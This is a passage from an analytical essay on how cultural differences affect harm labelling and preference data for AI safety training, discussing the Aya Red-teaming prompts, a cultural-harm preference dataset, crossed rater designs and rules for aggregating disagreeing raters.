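In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) separate harms that people recognise around the world from those that require local knowledge to recognise. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts and label each one "global" or "local". A question about how many laundry capsules would be needed for suicide is global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated is local, because a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group the country's education system has left out.

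Of the 7,419 prompts in this collection, called Aya Red-teaming, 34% are labeled local. The share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, which may reflect how the writers understood the task as much as real differences between cultures. The labels also don't measure severity, so the global harms can include trivial ones and the local harms can include grave ones, such as a coded phrase that calls for an attack on a minority.

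Collecting data on local harms may also help with global ones. Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on safety data in six of the languages. They report that training on local harms alone reduced harmful responses to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. If this holds generally, a developer with a limited budget wouldn't have to choose between local and global harms.

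But the training prompts were reworded from the same collection as the test prompts, which made it easier to do well on the test. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the native speakers contributed examples of local dangers but not their preferences about how a model should respond.

### A preference dataset for cultural harm

Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, went further and built a preference dataset for cultural harm, meaning responses that misrepresent or demean a culture. The thesis covers 11 cultures, identified by language. It also divides questions into global and local, but defines the terms differently. A global question is one that someone could ask about any culture by adding its name, while a local question concerns something specific to one culture.

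Before the new training, seven of the nine models tested gave harmful answers to local questions more often than to global ones. But in conversations with several turns, all nine did worse on the global questions. So the tests don't show that models are always less safe on local subjects.

The headline result is that harmful outputs from one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 71.96% to 3.07%. Those figures come from different tests. The first is the model's rate on local questions before training, and the second is its rate on global questions afterwards. The matching figures for single questions are:

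| Test questions | Before training | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 71.96% | 38.67% | 2.35% |
| Global | 17.69% | 14.74% | 3.07% |

ORPO, like DPO, trains a language model directly on comparisons. It improved results on local questions by even more than the headline figure, but on global questions by much less. The model's rate of refusing harmless prompts on a general test hardly changed.

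GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged whether each answer was harmful, and four people with AI safety experience decided the cases where the two models disagreed. Students had checked the test questions for each culture, but the thesis doesn't describe a similar group judging the answers. An answer that people from the culture would find insulting could therefore have passed if both AI judges missed it.

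The dataset's design also determined most of the preferences used for training. In one type of comparison, it always ranked a Llama model's safe answer above a Mistral model's harmful one, so the Mistral model under test may have partly learned to avoid the style of Mistral's harmful answers. In the other type, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers. The experiment shows that training on comparisons can greatly reduce responses that AI judges consider culturally harmful, but it doesn't show that the trained model matches what people in those cultures prefer. It also concerns stereotypes and insults much more than threats to life.

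### How the two gaps multiply

A developer who wants to know how a particular culture judges a rare severe harm needs both the harm and the right rater to appear in the same comparison. If $n$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ the frequency of the harm and $g$ the group's share of the raters, the expected number of such judgements is

$$n \times p \times g$$

For 10,000 random comparisons, a harm that arises once in 10,000 and a group that supplies 5% of the raters, this gives

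$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.05 = 0.05$$

If each comparison has one rater, assigned at random, the developer would need 200,000 comparisons to expect a single judgement, and one person's opinion is weak evidence about a culture.

Closing only one gap doesn't help enough. The next table keeps the total at 10,000 comparisons.

| How the developer collects the data | Comparisons about the harm | Expected judgements by the group |
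|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.05 |
| With the group raised to 25% of raters | 1 | 0.25 |
| With 200 comparisons about the harm | 200 | 10 |
| With both changes | 200 | 50 |

Even the last row has a weakness, because the group's 50 judgements would each cover a different case that no other group judged. If its raters objected more often than other raters did, the developer couldn't tell whether they were stricter or had happened to see worse cases.

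### Having every group judge the same cases

A crossed design solves this problem by giving every item to raters from every group. Suppose a developer prepares 200 severe-harm items and has ten people from each of the four cultural quadrants judge each one:

$$200 \times 4 \times 10 = 8{,}000 \text{ judgements}$$

Each quadrant would supply 2,000 judgements. A random sample would need about 400 million comparisons to get 2,000 judgements of the one-in-10,000 harm from a group that makes up 5% of the raters.

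The design is practical. Four of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, including the survey of Facebook users, already contain balanced ratings of the same items from different countries. Only one of the eight, D3, also balanced its raters by age and gender within each cultural zone, and a new study should do the same within each quadrant. If each person judged 50 items, the study would need 40 people per quadrant and, at two minutes per judgement, about 270 hours of work in total.

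Each item could contain a prompt and two responses, so that the results would be useful for training. Raters would choose the better response, then mark whether each one was acceptable and how much harm it could do. That would avoid recording a dangerous response as "preferred" only because the other was worse.

The design is better at measuring general differences between quadrants than differences on a single item. With ten raters per quadrant, the share who object to an item would have to differ by roughly 45 percentage points between two quadrants for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Eight objectors in one quadrant and two in the other would be enough, but seven and four would not.

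Averages over all 200 items would be more precise, as long as enough different people took part. If the share of items a person calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, this variation alone gives an average over 40 people a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the same ten people judged every item, the standard error would be 4.7 points for the same number of judgements.

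Because the items are chosen deliberately, they can't show how often the harms occur in real use. They omit everyday preferences, such as how formal a reply should be, and any harm the designers didn't think of. Two hundred items may also be too few to train a reward model well, though they would make a good test of one. With ten raters per quadrant, the dataset could also hide disputes between countries or between religious groups in the same country.

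Ordinary raters from any quadrant may also fail to recognise a technical danger. Specialists could first write a short note on what each response would enable someone to do, and raters could then judge whether a chatbot should give that response. This would separate questions of fact from questions of value. No published study appears to have tried the whole arrangement.

One dataset can therefore serve both aims if it combines a broad sample of ordinary comparisons with a crossed set of severe cases. In a dataset of 200,000 judgements, the crossed set would make up only 4%. The developer should label the two parts and record each rater's group, because averaging all the judgements together would hide the information the crossed set was meant to collect.

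### Who pays for a wrong verdict?

Even perfect data about disagreement doesn't determine what a model should do. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a public post congratulating a named neighbour on leaving their religion, and the chatbot writes a friendly message. Ten people from each of four groups judge the response. One person in group A calls it unsafe, as do one in B, two in C and eight in D. Many of the raters in D live where people who leave their religion risk being attacked.

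Suppose the eight objectors in D consider the possible harm grave, while the other four consider it minor. In the severity-weighted vote below, a grave objection counts as ten votes and every other judgement counts as one.

| Rule | Result | Verdict | Who suffers if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12 of 40 object | Safe | The neighbour, who may be attacked |
| Unsafe if most raters in any group object | 8 of 10 in D object | Unsafe | Users whose neighbours face no danger |
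| Votes weighted by severity | 84 votes for unsafe, 28 for safe | Unsafe | The same users |

The majority rule puts the risk on someone who may never have used the chatbot. It also ignores the people most likely to know about the danger.

The any-group rule protects the neighbour but produces more false alarms as groups are added. If each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless response, four groups will block it 19% of the time and ten groups 40% of the time. The rule can also hurt people in the objecting group. If most raters in D objected to any friendly discussion of leaving a religion, someone there who was quietly losing their faith would get no help.

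Weighting votes by severity accounts for how much is at stake, but the result depends on the weights. In the example, the vote would be tied if a grave objection counted as three votes, and the response would pass if it counted as two. If it counted as ten, any four of the 40 raters could block a response by calling their objections grave, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Even honest raters' answers can imply very different weights depending on how the researcher asks, as the earlier contrast between 15 times and 1.9 times shows.

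Accepting more false alarms makes sense when the harm is severe and irreversible, because a user who doesn't get a congratulatory post loses much less than a neighbour who is attacked. The same caution about mild offence would let each group censor everyone else. A developer could therefore use the any-group rule only when objectors describe a specific and serious danger, and have someone check that the danger is real.

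The best response may be to ask whether the neighbour wants the news made public. All four groups might accept that, but none of the three rules would produce it, and raters can choose it only if it is among the candidate responses.

### Should some harms be ruled out whatever raters prefer?

One side of this dispute holds that some limits should not depend on how many people support them. Jiang and colleagues mostly argue for adapting rules to each country, but they accept that universal rules may be advisable for harms such as child exploitation and killing. They point out that local norms are not necessarily ethical, and that a platform shouldn't follow users who support ethnic cleansing.

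Catastrophic harms are another reason for fixed limits. An engineered disease could spread far beyond the country where someone released it, so most of its victims would have had no say in that country's preferences.

On the other side, Jiang and colleagues argue that platforms' rules are often American ideals translated into other languages, and that translation can't add harms that the rules' writers never understood. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make others understand a harm because their shared language has no concept for it. Fricker's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with stalking because a woman has no way to describe her experience in terms he understands. People writing a list of harms might similarly miss the cruelty in the question about the Badjao.

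A list can therefore forbid things that only its authors' culture objects to, or leave out grave harms that its authors don't recognise. Keeping the list short reduces the first problem but not the second.

People can also agree that a category of harm is wrong but disagree about which cases belong in it. Nearly everyone opposes terrorism, but a government and its opponents may disagree about whether an armed group is a terrorist organisation. A rule against helping anyone make a weapon that could kill thousands leaves less room for such disputes, because it describes an act and its consequences rather than a type of person.

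The case for fixed limits is strongest for a few acts that would kill or gravely injure people who never consented to the risk. Setting such limits would still impose a judgement on anyone who disagreed, but allowing the acts would impose something far worse on their victims. Beyond those acts, the case weakens quickly, and people from the affected cultures should help decide which acts are prohibited and how the limits apply. Developers can't leave these decisions to a method that gives the strongest minority disagreements the least weight, because it would treat a warning about a real local danger the same way as a call for persecution.
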